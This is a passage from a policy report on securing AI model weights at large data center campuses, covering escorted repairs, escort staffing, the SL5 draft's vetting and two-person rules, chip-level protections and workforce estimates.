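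The data halls belong inside the protected area from the day the weights arrive. The owner could take a hall out of the area for a refit if cleared staff first shut down the machines, removed the storage and disconnected the network links. The owner would also need a solid barrier beside the neighboring hall and a thorough inspection before the weights came back. Construction workers could then work without several hundred escorts, but the whole hall would be out of use.

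Rooms that hold encryption keys or complete, readable copies of the weights need the tightest limits. The SCIF rules have a comparable category, an inner area for storing especially restricted material. Visitors may enter it only when everything they are not authorized to see is locked away, and a person authorized for all of it must watch them constantly. At an AI campus, permanent cleared staff should probably do nearly all the repairs in these rooms, which seems manageable because the rooms would hold few machines.

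### One repair from request to exit

Suppose a network switch fails in an operating data hall and only the manufacturer's technician can replace and configure it. The site follows the SCIF rules and has adopted NIST's maintenance controls.

The site's own staff first submit a request that names the machine, the fault, the tools and the replacement part. A manager approves the job and checks that the manufacturer is on the site's list of authorized maintenance firms. The manager should also ask whether a cleared employee could do the work, because the National Counterintelligence and Security Center wants sites to use cleared maintenance staff as far as possible. In an urgent case, NIST lets the site issue a temporary credential, valid for a single use or a very short period.

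The technician shows government-issued identification at the gate. A guard records the technician's name, employer and citizenship, the purpose of the visit, the host's name, the date and the time in the visitor log. The SCIF rules require the site to keep this entry for two years. If the technician claims to hold a clearance but staff can't confirm it, the technician may still enter under escort, without access to anything classified.

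Guards then inspect the technician's bag and tools. The industrial security rule, 32 CFR Part 117, governs such searches at companies that hold classified contracts. Its section *Safeguarding classified information* (eCFR) requires these companies to post notices that people entering or leaving are subject to inspection, but lets them search a random sample instead of everyone. The operators of a campus that guards model weights would probably want to search everyone who enters a hall.

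The phone stays in a locker. The SCIF rules treat a smartphone as a high-risk device, because it can record and transmit, and a portable computer as medium-risk. Neither may enter unless the site has reduced the risk to low. NIST also says staff should inspect maintenance tools for unauthorized changes and scan diagnostic media for malicious code. Many of these checks are easier if the site owns the diagnostic laptop, loads the manufacturer's software onto it, and never lets it leave.

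Before the technician reaches the hall, cleared staff switch on a warning light or put up signs so that colleagues know an uncleared person is present. They lock or cover screens, put away rack diagrams, and move any running jobs off the affected machines.

Before an uncleared person starts work, NIST's control MA-5(1) also requires staff to clear all the temporary memory in the system and remove or disconnect every storage device that keeps its data without power. If they can't do this for some component, the site needs another safeguard. Staff can do it for a single server by cutting the power and pulling the drives. It is harder to do for a switch with built-in storage, or for a rack in which dozens of AI chips share one fast network and the neighboring chips are still running a model.

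FedRAMP's *Maintenance*, guidance from the federal program that approves cloud services for government use, requires only the escort part of MA-5(1) for its Class C baseline and omits the part on clearing memory and removing storage. On such a system, the escort may be the only safeguard keeping the technician from readable data.

During the work, the escort follows the approved procedure line by line. The escort compares the serial number of the new switch with the one on the order, watches each cable come out and go back, and stops the job if the technician opens a different machine. When the switch needs configuring, it is safest for the escort to type the commands as the technician dictates them. This slows the work, but it gives the escort time to question each command.

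The record of the job should include the date and time, a description of the work, the names of the technician and the escort, and any parts that staff removed or replaced. STIG Viewer, a website that reproduces Defense Department security controls, lists an older control that goes further by requiring the escort to record all of the technician's activities in a maintenance log. If someone finds altered firmware six months later, investigators would want the commands, the firmware version and the serial numbers of the old and new switches, so an entry reading "replaced switch, 14:10 to 15:35" wouldn't help them much.

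Before the failed switch can leave the site, NIST requires a designated person to approve its removal and staff to wipe it. A separate control covers the record of parts entering and leaving. The site may also decide to destroy the switch. Staff must wipe any tools that have picked up the site's data, unless the tools stay on the premises. Under the industrial security rule, anyone carrying classified material out of the site needs authorization. Staff check that the security controls affected by the repair still work before they put the switch back into service.

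### What the escort has to understand

Escort rules differ most on whether the escort must understand the work. The clearest rule, MA-5, requires organizations to choose supervisors with "technical competence" in the maintenance at hand, and the stricter MA-5(1) requires escorts who are fully cleared and technically qualified. The Defense Department control on STIG Viewer uses nearly the same words. PE-2(3), which covers entry to the building rather than repair of the machines, requires only that the escort have the right physical access.

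The SCIF rules follow a similar pattern. Under the general rule, uncleared visitors need a cleared escort who has been briefed on escort duties. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center requires escorts for people who install or maintain telecommunications devices to be "technically knowledgeable" as well. Its rule for alarm repairs requires an escort for any technician without the right clearance but sets no technical standard for the escort. This is odd, since a bad alarm repair could leave the whole room unprotected.

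Other rules set a lower standard. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, requires "an authorized person" to escort uncleared people in areas that hold classified material if the site can't otherwise prevent exposure. The industrial security rule's sections on safeguarding and visitors don't address escorted repairs. The only paragraph on escorts in the safeguarding section concerns people who accompany classified shipments. The section on visitors, copied in CustomsMobile's *Visits and meetings*, applies when the host expects to disclose classified information, which should not happen during an escorted repair.

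Together, the rules suggest two grades of escort. A campus could train the first in days to notice if a cleaner or painter touches a rack, photographs a screen or wanders off. An escort watching a firmware update needs to know what the update should look like, so this second grade would come from the campus's own engineers.

Sites may be less able to use escorts of either grade for work on classified systems. NIST also lists optional controls that require everyone who maintains a classified system to be a US citizen with a clearance for the most sensitive information on it. A site that adopts those controls can still escort an uncleared painter, but it can't let an uncleared technician work on the classified servers, even under escort.

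### How many escorts a site needs

A rough estimate takes three steps:

- Posts per shift = uncleared workers per shift ÷ workers per escort, rounded up
- Escort hours per week = posts × hours per shift × shifts per day × days per week
- Full-time escorts = escort hours per week ÷ 40, rounded up

Suppose a site runs two eight-hour shifts a day, seven days a week, with 40 uncleared workers inside the protected area on each shift and one escort for every five of them. It needs eight escorts on duty per shift, or 8 × 8 × 2 × 7 = 896 escort-hours a week. At 40 hours a week each, that is 22.4, or about 23, full-time escorts.

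That figure does not account for leave, illness or training. The last column of the table allows each escort a total of six weeks a year for these.

| Workers per escort | Posts per shift | Escort hours per week | Full-time escorts | With six weeks' absence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 4,480 | 112 | 127 |
| 2 | 20 | 2,240 | 56 | 64 |
| 3 | 14 | 1,568 | 40 | 45 |
| 5 | 8 | 896 | 23 | 26 |
| 8 | 5 | 560 | 14 | 16 |
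| 10 | 4 | 448 | 12 | 13 |

The ratio of escorts to uncleared workers matters more than anything else in the calculation. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center leaves it to the SCIF's security officer to decide case by case, and NIST's controls on access and maintenance don't set a number, so one escort for five workers is an assumption. Escorts must keep uncleared people under observation at all times, so the practical limit is how many people one escort can see, which depends on the work and the room.

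An average can also hide a shortage of skilled escorts. Suppose 30 of the 40 workers are pulling cable in open groups of ten, and the other 10 are vendor technicians working on servers in pairs. The cable crews need three posts and the technicians need five, so the total is still eight. But the technicians' five posts require escorts who understand servers, so 14 of the 23 escorts need that knowledge.

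The site needs even more escorts when workers are spread out. If the 40 workers are in 20 pairs in different rooms, it needs 20 escorts on each shift, even if its policy allows one escort for every five workers. The total rises from 23 to 56. Managers can save a good deal by scheduling jobs in the same hall at the same time.

The calculation also helps show when escorting is worth it. Filling 40 places on those shifts takes 112 full-time workers. If each escort can watch five workers, the site needs 23 cleared escorts instead of 112 cleared workers. The site would do better to clear the workers if each one needed a separate escort, because it would then need 112 cleared escorts.

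The result changes if worker turnover is high. Filling 40 places on each of two daily shifts takes 29,200 worker shifts a year. If each visitor stays for only five shifts, the site will receive 5,840 different people a year. Even if every visitor has their own escort, clearing 112 escorts is far easier than clearing 5,840 visitors. So the cleared core should include anyone who comes in most weeks, whoever employs them, and the site should keep its escorts for people who rarely come.

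### Objections to escorting

Escorts get tired and bored. Since wartime research on radar operators, psychologists have found that people watching for rare events miss more of them as the watch goes on. An escort may stand behind technicians for years without seeing an attack. An escort with a procedure to follow has more to do than a radar operator, so attention may decline more slowly, but it will probably still be worse in the eighth hour than in the first.

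Supporters can reply that a site can give escorts active tasks, such as reading out serial numbers and ticking off steps, and can relieve them regularly. If the site in the example added one relief escort for every four posts, it would have 10 posts and need 28 full-time escorts, before allowing for absences. Cameras are a cheaper backup. NIST notes that organizations can record video for later review without watching it live. A recording helps an investigation but does not stop a theft in progress.

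Familiarity may be a worse problem than fatigue. By a technician's twentieth visit, the escort knows the technician well and feels rude standing so close. The escort takes a phone call while the technician carries on working. Rotating escorts would help, but a site with only a few qualified escorts for each type of machine can't do it often.

A more serious objection is that an escort may watch an entire attack without recognizing it. Microsoft's "digital escorts", who supervised foreign engineers working remotely on government cloud systems, faced this problem when the engineers knew more than the escorts did.

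Better-qualified escorts solve only part of this problem, because no one can tell by looking at a sealed chip whether it contains an extra circuit. Reducing what the escort has to recognize is more promising. Staff can remove the storage before the visit, have the technician swap whole units instead of repairing them in place, and compare the firmware with a known good copy before reconnecting anything. Once staff have wiped the failed unit, the technician can open it on a bench outside the protected area.

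Clearing the technician wouldn't reveal an altered part either, and if a foreign service has recruited a cleared technician who works alone, nobody is in the room to notice. An uncleared technician with a competent escort may be safer, at least for a short, well-defined job. The best protection would be a cleared technician with a second cleared person watching, but every repair would then need two cleared people, who are scarce.

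Escorts can also become the bottleneck, and delays grow quickly as they get busier. In the simplest queueing model, with one escort and requests that arrive at random, the average wait equals the average length of a job multiplied by *b* ÷ (1 − *b*), where *b* is the share of time that the escort is busy. If jobs average two hours, technicians wait an average of two hours when the escort is busy half the time and 18 hours when the escort is busy 90 percent of the time. Waits are much shorter with a pool of escorts, but a site that wants fast repairs still has to pay for escorts who are often idle.

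But many repairs can wait. A large AI campus can leave some failed servers switched off for a few days and have a technician replace them in one visit. Faults in cooling, power or alarms are often more urgent. When a SCIF's alarm system fails, the National Counterintelligence and Security Center requires a technician to begin repairs within four hours of the fault signal or request, and cleared staff must normally occupy the room around the clock until the system works again. In a fire or a medical emergency, crews enter immediately with whatever escort is practical, and sign a statement afterwards if they have seen anything classified. A site needs some escorts on call at night for these cases, and the staffing formula doesn't include them.

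The last objection is that technical escorts come from the same small group of cleared engineers that the site needs for its own maintenance. An engineer who can supervise a server repair could often do it, so using them as an escort seems wasteful. This objection is probably right for routine board swaps, and it is consistent with the SCIF rules' preference for cleared maintenance staff.

An escort can supervise specialized work without being able to do it. A good data center engineer can follow a written procedure for a switch, a pump controller or a battery system, and notice when a technician departs from it, without knowing how to diagnose faults in all three. Even an engineer who could make a repair may need the manufacturer's technician, because the manufacturer may keep its diagnostic software to itself or refuse to honor the warranty if someone else opens the machine. One cleared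 generalist can supervise many specialists over a year, as long as the manufacturers supply procedures detailed enough to check the work against. An owner would do well to require these in the purchase contract, because a manufacturer has little reason to provide them after the sale.

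## The case for company vetting and hardware protection

Even a small group of cleared staff needs a government sponsor, and a company running only its own models doesn't have one. Finding a sponsor would not shorten the investigations, and it would do almost nothing for staff who aren't US citizens. Supporters of company vetting want each AI company to grade its own jobs by risk, investigate the people who fill them, and decide who may enter the protected area. The company would also use machines that keep model weights encrypted everywhere except inside the chips that run them.

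The most detailed public plan along these lines seems to be version 0.1 of the SL5 standard, which Thiergart and colleagues published in March 2026. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit project that wants AI companies to be able to reach Security Level 5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. They plan for an attack equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion and a government's infrastructure. OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief both contributed, though according to the draft, contributors do not necessarily endorse everything in it. The best current practices at AI companies don't reach Security Level 5, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's project page, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

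### Five sensitivity levels

The draft assigns every job in the company to one of five sensitivity levels. SenL-1 covers ordinary corporate access, and SenL-5 covers the custodians of the model weights. The company reviews the level of each job once a year, or sooner if the job's duties or access change significantly.

At every level, the worker fills in a "Private SF-86", modeled on the SF-86 questionnaire that applicants for a government clearance complete. The private version covers similar topics, but the company may use only sources that a private employer can lawfully consult. The table shows what each level adds to the requirements of the levels below it.

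| Level | Vetting | What the worker agrees to |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 | Questionnaire and baseline checks, with rescreening every 18 months | Nondisclosure and monitoring |
| SenL-2 | Questionnaire and deeper checks | The same as SenL-1 |
| SenL-3 | Deeper checks again | Reporting foreign contacts, limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Interviews with the worker and with references | Giving notice of travel, accepting that some actions need two people |
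| SenL-5 | Interviews, with rescreening every 13 months | Special rules for custodians, restrictions after leaving the company |

A company would rescreen its weight custodians only about 1.4 times as often as people with an ordinary corporate account. The top levels differ more from the lower ones in interviews and monitoring. At the bottom two levels, monitoring consists of periodic criminal-record checks and account audits, while at SenL-5 the company closely watches how custodians use the most restricted systems. The company also rescreens anyone who moves to a more sensitive job or whose monitoring turns up a warning sign. If somebody has to start work before vetting is complete, the company must add other safeguards until it is.

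Vendor technicians are hard to include in a scheme like this because they work for someone else. NPSA, the British government's authority on physical and personnel security, recommends that data centers apply the same personnel measures to contractors as to their own employees. An AI company could write that into its contracts. But a technician who services switches for five AI companies might have to fill in five long questionnaires about their finances and foreign relatives, and some manufacturers would probably refuse to make their staff do this. A shared vetting body would help, if the companies could agree on one.

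The company also approves its own building, with its security chief or site security manager taking the place of the government's accrediting official. This saves time, but a security chief who rejects a finished hall costs their employer a great deal of money, which a government official doesn't have to worry about. Thiergart and colleagues list the value of this self-certification as an open question.

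### Pairs and escorts

The draft allows only people at SenL-5 to enter a Red Zone, its term for the protected area, without an escort, and it requires two authorized people to be present at all times. Everyone else needs a SenL-5 escort throughout, and the site logs everything they do. These rules apply to vendor technicians and even to the company's own SenL-4 staff, who have already been interviewed. The rules for SCIFs are looser and usually let a cleared person work alone.

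In the earlier example, only the manufacturer's technician can replace the failed network switch. Under the SL5 draft, the technician can't count as one of the two authorized people, so two custodians have to be present, and a two-hour job takes four hours of custodians' time. If the custodians could do the repair themselves, it would take the same four hours. The company therefore has little reason to let a vendor technician in, except for jobs that need the manufacturer's skill or software, and good reason to train custodians to fix machines.

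The pairs rule can also double the number of escorts. The earlier example had 40 outside workers on each of two daily shifts, with one escort for every five workers, and needed 23 full-time escorts. With two custodians for every five workers, the site needs 45. The control doesn't specify how close the second custodian must be. If any two custodians in the same hall are enough, the site needs between 23 and 45. If a hall always has someone inside, keeping one pair there around the clock takes nine full-time custodians, not counting cover for leave.

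In return, a foreign intelligence service that has recruited one custodian still has to fool or recruit another. Thiergart and colleagues consider this safeguard especially important because private vetting is limited. They apply the same idea to typed commands, requiring two people, at least one of them a SenL-5 custodian, to approve sensitive operations on the weights. The company can enforce this by splitting a cryptographic key so that neither person can act alone.

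The rule causes more trouble in research offices than in data halls. The draft puts every place from which someone can reach the protected network inside a Red Zone, including remote offices in cities such as San Francisco. Read literally, it requires a researcher at a desk there to have either SenL-5, the top level, or a custodian standing by. The draft describes SenL-5 as a level for weight custodians, so giving it to hundreds of researchers would defeat the purpose. The task force is working on the next version, according to *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, a mentor page for the MATS research training program. This seems an obvious thing to fix.

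### Machines with nothing to read

The plan's hardware protections keep the weights encrypted at as many stages as possible. They are meant to limit what a technician could take even if both custodians looked away.

The first step is attestation, in which each AI chip proves what it is. The manufacturer builds a secret identity key into the chip, where the rest of the server can't read it. When the chip starts up, it takes a cryptographic measurement of its firmware and signs the result with a protected key. The computer that supplies the weights checks the signature and the measurement before sending anything sensitive. If a technician fits a counterfeit board or loads altered firmware, the check should fail and the machine should receive no weights, which covers one of the gaps in escorting.

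The weights then travel to the chip encrypted, and the chip decrypts them internally. The host, the ordinary computer that the AI chips plug into, must not be able to read the weights, so the draft requires the chip itself to control access to its memory. The chip blocks the host's access to that memory before decrypting anything and restores it only after encrypting the results. Someone who takes over the host, perhaps through a diagnostic laptop, should find only encrypted data.

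Large models run on many chips at once, so the links between chips carry sensitive data too. The draft requires encryption on those links so that someone who taps a cable can't read the data. Inside the chip, the data has to be readable for the computation to work, which makes the chip the best physical target. Tamper protection therefore uses sensors to detect attempts to open or probe the chip, and the chip may respond by erasing its secrets.

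The draft also caps how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights, using hardware that software can't override. The time a thief needs is the size of the model divided by the speed of the link. At 10 megabits per second, a one-terabyte model would take about nine days to leak out. Stretching that to a year would require a cap of about 250 kilobits per second, and all the model's legitimate output would have to fit under it too. The draft doesn't set a figure, but it suggests saving capacity by removing the model's working notes before its answers leave the enclosure.

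A network speed limit doesn't stop someone from carrying out a drive in a bag. The draft even makes such drives necessary, because any transfer too big for the cap must go by encrypted physical media, with one person carrying the drives and another holding the keys. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) explains another reason storage matters. During training, a system regularly saves checkpoints so that it can recover from a fault, and each checkpoint is a portable copy of the model. Encrypting the chips would therefore protect very little if the checkpoint store were left readable.

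This approach is more promising for model weights than for most secrets because the weights are so large. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, points out that nobody can memorize terabytes or pass them on in conversation. But in *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, Thiergart warned that the secret behind a better training method may be only a couple of lines of code. Hardware can't stop a researcher from remembering that. A repair technician is much less likely to come across it, so hardware protection works better against the risk from technicians than the risk from researchers.

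Like clearances, this hardware protects less against sabotage than against theft. Chips that erase themselves when disturbed give a saboteur another way to stop work.

### Where today's chips fall short

In March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues wrote that commercial AI chips did not yet meet their requirements. Their draft calls for the AI chip to control both memory protection and code checking, but on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, both depended on a secure area in the host's main processor. They also noted that the threat models behind commercial chips exclude physical attacks. This is a serious gap for a repair policy, because a technician with tools and a few minutes alone could carry out such an attack.

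In a subtler attack, which the draft calls a composition attack, a compromised host instructs the chip to perform a series of permitted operations that together copy the weights out piece by piece. Checking that every operation carries a valid signature doesn't stop this. One possible fix is to have the chip's firmware accept operations only in an approved order, as a 2024 research design called Ascend-CC does. Another is to bundle the operations into larger blocks that engineers have checked in advance. The task force doesn't know whether either would work well for training and research.

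Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view of the hardware in *AI Security Priorities*. Most of them work at RAND or Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI labs. They drew on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 specialists and leaders, who ranked confidential computing, which encrypts data while a chip is using it, fourth in importance among the priorities they scored. But even the most advanced systems of this kind depend on dozens of components, and a flaw in any one can expose the weights.

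Gekker and colleagues eventually want a "secure weight module", a sealed device that stores a model's weights, does all the computation internally, and exposes only a narrow set of functions. It would have no operating system to attack. They report that leading firms estimate it would take 18 months to four years to develop tamper resistance able to withstand a capable state, and they expect the complete module to take several years. Even a perfect module would not stop a rival from querying the model and training a copy on its answers.

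A sealed module would also change repairs. Staff couldn't open it to find a fault, so they would have to rely on its error reports. The designers would need to make sure those reports didn't leak the weights. A technician would swap the whole unit.

Chip buyers can do little to get security features sooner, because manufacturers have to design them into a chip before production starts. A company that wants them must negotiate years ahead. The SL5 draft tells companies to put the features into purchase contracts and then test a sample of the delivered chips. Testing is important because the chip's built-in key comes from its manufacturer. If a foreign intelligence service altered the design at the factory, the chip might pass attestation and still leak the weights.

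Until such chips arrive, hardware can make theft slower and riskier, but it can't replace watching the technician. A company that relaxed its escort rules today because its chips offer confidential computing would be relying on the chips to stop an attack that their makers don't promise to stop.

### What a company can't find out

Commercial employment checks typically cover only criminal records and past jobs, according to Gekker and colleagues. A clearance investigation also looks at money problems, foreign contacts and travel, drug use, mental health treatment and social media. They cite North Korean operatives who got US technology jobs with stolen identities, and a former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for the benefit of China.

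The Private SF-86 includes many of the missing questions, but a company is less able than the government to check the answers or punish lies. It can't search intelligence files to learn whether an applicant's business partner works for a foreign service. Lying on a government form can lead to prosecution in some cases, while lying to an employer usually leads, at worst, to losing the job, which would hardly deter someone sent by a foreign intelligence service. Federal disability law also limits the medical questions that a private employer may ask.

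State law restricts how a company can investigate someone's background. California, where most leading AI companies have their headquarters, is the hardest case. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* describes the state's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act, which applies when an employer uses an outside firm to investigate someone's background. The employer has to tell the person in writing what the inquiry covers, get written permission, and let the person request a copy of the report.

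These protections are reasonable for someone applying to work in a shop, but they cause trouble when investigators are looking for a spy. An applicant found to have regular contact with a foreign intelligence officer can request the report, learn what the investigators know, and pass it on. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, an organization that works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the law can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence at all.

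The law probably matters less for technicians than for researchers, because it would not normally cover a technician hired in Texas to work at a campus in Texas. Thiergart and colleagues still list monitoring in California and Illinois as an open question. Illinois has a strict law on biometric data, which could affect a site that scans fingerprints or faces at its doors.

Thiergart and colleagues call their five levels the strongest feasible private approximation of the clearance system, but question whether private vetting is enough for Security Level 5 at all. They suggest that companies may need classified contracts, shared government information or new legal powers. Their plan for company vetting is the best one, yet they doubt that it can work without the government, at least against the attackers they have in mind. This doubt does not rule out private vetting for a company that is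 mainly worried about criminals or a disgruntled employee.

Government vetting has limits too. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) warns that even world-class personnel security can't eliminate the risk from insiders, because foreign agents are so hard to catch. The gap between company and government vetting may therefore be smaller than it appears.

Several proposals would close part of this gap without giving anyone a clearance. Gekker and colleagues suggest that the government could run selected parts of a clearance investigation, such as a check for links to foreign intelligence. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, an essay for the Institute for Progress, Nevo wants CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, to work with DCSA, the main clearance investigator, to design screening for sensitive AI jobs. Nevo accepts that this screening may need exceptions to employment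 law and cites the rules for nuclear plants as a precedent.

Just Security proposes that the government build on the vetting help that NSPM-11 offers. Officials would keep the sensitive findings to themselves and give the company only a recommendation on access. Congress could also override the California law for a narrow set of sensitive AI jobs. This would avoid showing a report to a suspected spy, but it would create a fairness problem because a rejected worker could lose a career over a finding that neither they nor their employer had seen. Any such system would need some form of appeal.

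Think-tank papers on data center security have given less attention to vetting staff than to protecting machines. The IAPS paper recommends a security standard, research funding, incident reporting and moving supply chains out of China. The Foundation for American Innovation names insiders among the main threats and finds that the common security standards were not designed for AI training, but its near-term advice concerns checkpoints, management networks and incident plans. Neither paper recommends any particular vetting of staff. Nevo goes furthest, calling for government-owned AI data centers restricted to vetted people needed to run them.

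### Foreign staff and technology control plans

Company vetting can allow access for foreign staff, which is a large part of the case for it. Just Security cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology that, as of July 2023, about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated. A clearance rule would exclude a smaller share, since some of these researchers are now US citizens and others were born American and studied abroad. The estimate also covers researchers, so it is of little use for judging the effect on electricians. Still, an AI company that admitted only US citizens would lose many of the people who build its models.

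Other industries already have a way to employ foreign staff around sensitive technology. Under US export rules, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country counts as an export to that person's country of nationality. Green-card holders are exempt because they count as US persons. Chipmakers, aerospace firms and universities comply through technology control plans, which are written procedures for who may see what and under which conditions. The Commerce Department looks for management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation in these plans.

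An AI company has to adapt the usual plan, because logging who opened a controlled file can miss controlled information that an AI model writes into a new document on request. Just Security therefore recommends logging employees' prompts to internal models and the models' outputs.

It would also match the vetting to the job, much as the SL5 draft does. Most foreign employees would need only a check of their immigration status and government watch lists. People who test unreleased models for dangerous knowledge of weapons or hacking would answer questions about their foreign travel, contacts and financial ties. The few who could copy raw weights would get the most thorough review, based on the government's guidelines for clearance cases, with continuous vetting afterwards. Defense export rules offer some support for this approach, because in certain cases they let a company judge foreign employees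 by their contacts and conduct instead of nationality alone.

Some jobs will need an export license anyway. Each application covers one person and includes a resume, and the employee has to stay away from the controlled work until the government decides. Partner countries have some exemptions, but Chinese citizens have no comparable one, and the policy for defense technology is to refuse their applications. Good hardware could let many repairs go ahead without a license. A foreign technician who swaps a sealed unit full of encrypted data presumably receives no controlled technology from the model, although the equipment's own manuals might be controlled.

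A company's own plan offers little protection if the government changes its mind, as an order in June 2026 showed. On 12 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a license to export or transfer its Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 models to any destination or foreign person, including foreign persons in the United States. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide. It also cut off its own foreign employees. After two weeks of negotiation, the department lifted the order on 30 June, and Anthropic began to restore access.

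The order based access solely on nationality, so foreign employees lost it even if they had passed all of Anthropic's vetting. Just Security warns that the government could restrict access to future models from any company in the same way. It also cites a report by The Information that officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees from the most advanced models but dropped the idea after companies objected.

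At a site that follows the SL5 draft, a repeat of the June letter could stop repairs as well as research. The letter was about access to the models, and it is unclear whether it would have covered a custodian with only physical access to the machines. A cautious company would probably assume that it did. If half the custodians were foreign nationals, some shifts might have no authorized pair, and nobody could enter the hall to replace a failed part. A company that hires foreign custodians can guard against this by keeping enough US persons at SenL-5 to form a pair on every shift.

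## How many people a gigawatt campus needs

All three staffing plans get harder as more people have to enter the protected area. Clearing everyone gets harder fastest, because that plan also includes the concrete crews and crane operators who leave before the first server arrives. Skinner (2026) points out in *How many jobs do data centers create?* that jobs are one of the industry's main selling points. Companies therefore publish job totals for most large projects. They seldom explain how many of those people will work in the data halls or how often somebody will have to open a machine, so a security planner has to estimate both.

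### Announced jobs and workers on site

The Paducah project in Kentucky will occupy Energy Department land at a former uranium enrichment plant. *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) gives about 8,000 construction jobs and 600 permanent ones for a 1.8-gigawatt campus, with 2 gigawatts of new gas-fired generation and up to 2.6 gigawatts of batteries.

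Those figures overstate the data center's workforce and its size. Tamborrino (2026), in *$100B data center campus coming to DOE land in Kentucky*, reports that the utility capacity is 1.8 gigawatts and that the computers will draw about 1.2. The developers' *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) doesn't split the jobs between the power plant and the data center. If the gas plant and batteries took 100 of the 600 permanent jobs, the data center would have 500, or about 420 for each gigawatt of computing. These figures are forecasts for a campus that won't be complete until 2031 or 2032.

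The developer Crusoe is building the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, for Oracle and OpenAI. In January 2025, Crusoe had more than 1,000 construction workers there and expected more than 100 permanent jobs, including turbine operators, according to Advisor Perspectives (2025). Construction Owners, a trade site, later put the workforce at about 6,000 and the permanent jobs at about 300.

Oracle's running total for the first Abilene campus is some 8,000 people and 20 million hours, according to *Broken Bones, Lawsuits, and NDAs*, a Time investigation of worker safety (Chow, 2026). That averages 2,500 hours each, or about 42 weeks at the 60-hour week one electrician described. If only 8,000 people passed through a workforce of around 6,000, turnover was very low for a construction site, so Oracle may have left out people who came only briefly. Chow describes layers of contractors and subcontractors,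 and two of the people suing over injuries at the Abilene sites are delivery drivers. If everyone on site had to hold a clearance, drivers would need one too or would have to stop at the gate.

| Site | Capacity | Construction workers | Permanent jobs | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 0.82 GW of computing | About 6,000 | About 300 | Builders on site, permanent jobs forecast |
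| Paducah, Kentucky | 1.2 GW of computing | About 8,000 | About 600 | Announced, power plant included |
| Pecos, Texas | 2 GW | More than 6,000 at peak | "Hundreds" | Announced |
| Portsmouth, Ohio | 10 GW | 10,000 | More than 2,000 | Announced, may include power plants |
| El Paso, Texas | Not stated | More than 4,000 at peak | More than 300 | Announced |
| Northwest Louisiana | Not stated | 2,250 | 750 | Announced, several campuses |

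Skinner collected the figures for Microsoft's site in Pecos, Meta's in El Paso and Amazon's in Louisiana. The Department of Energy's *Partnership Ensures Affordable Energy, Powers AI Future at Portsmouth Site* (2026) gives the figures for Portsmouth, another former enrichment plant. The capacity figure for Abilene comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks large data centers by satellite.

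Some companies give the peak number of builders, while others seem to give everyone who will ever work on the project. Abilene's 6,000 may also include people working on a later phase, since Construction Digest expects the site to reach ten buildings and 1.5 gigawatts in December 2027. Payroll data would be better evidence, but little of it is public. *New Mexico puts $3M into Project Jupiter jobs in Santa Teresa* (D'Ammassa, 2026) reports that the state is subsidizing 95 hires at Project Jupiter, another Oracle and OpenAI site, but that figure covers only the jobs the state helps pay for.

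For a campus with one gigawatt of computing, 6,000 construction workers at the peak and 400 permanent staff seem reasonable planning figures. The permanent staff could be as few as 200, at Portsmouth's ratio, or as many as 500, at Paducah's ratio with the power plant included.

### Who would work inside the protected area

The next table splits the builders by stage. Its headcounts and shares are assumptions, except for the peak of 6,000. In the table, the protected area includes the data halls, control rooms and key-storage rooms, but not the power yard, main cooling plant or outer shell. Before the weights arrive, "inside" means in the space that will become the protected area.

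| Stage | Main trades inside | People on campus | Share inside | People inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground and structure | None yet | 3,000 | 0% | 0 |
| Power and cooling | Electricians, pipefitters, controls technicians | 6,000 | 25% | 1,500 |
| Machine installation | Riggers, fiber installers, server and network vendors | 3,000 | 50% | 1,500 |
| Testing | Commissioning engineers, programmers, factory representatives | 1,000 | 60% | 600 |
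| Refit of one building in ten | Electricians, pipefitters, riggers | 500 | 60% | 300 |

An owner who required clearances only for work in the future protected area would need at most 3,600 cleared workers for the original construction, and fewer if some people worked in more than one stage. Clearing everyone would take at least 8,000 clearances, judging by Abilene.

Suppose that, once the campus is running, 180 of its 400 permanent staff are server and network technicians, 100 maintain power and cooling equipment, 70 are guards, and 50 work in stores, cleaning and management. All the technicians would enter the halls, along with perhaps half the maintenance crew, 20 guards and 15 of the others. That makes a cleared core of 265 people, about a thirtieth of the number who built the campus. If the core were the same share of a permanent staff of 200 to 500, it would number roughly 130 to 330.

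In practice these stages overlap, because owners open buildings one at a time. Several thousand builders would then need clearances or escorts, unless each finished building has its own boundary.

Suppose the owner keeps the halls inside the protected area during a refit, and the 300 workers inside are split evenly between two daily shifts. With one escort for every five workers, the site needs 30 escorts on duty per shift, or 84 full-time escorts under the staffing formula used earlier.

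### What happens when a machine fails

At Google, monitoring software takes a faulty machine offline, and tests then run on it for many hours. *HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026) describes the repairs that follow. Each machine has more than 100 parts that a technician can replace on site. If the processor is suspect, the technician first removes and reconnects it, which is called reseating. If the machine fails its tests again, the technician replaces the processor, and after another failure, the motherboard. A single fault can therefore bring a technician into the hall several times.

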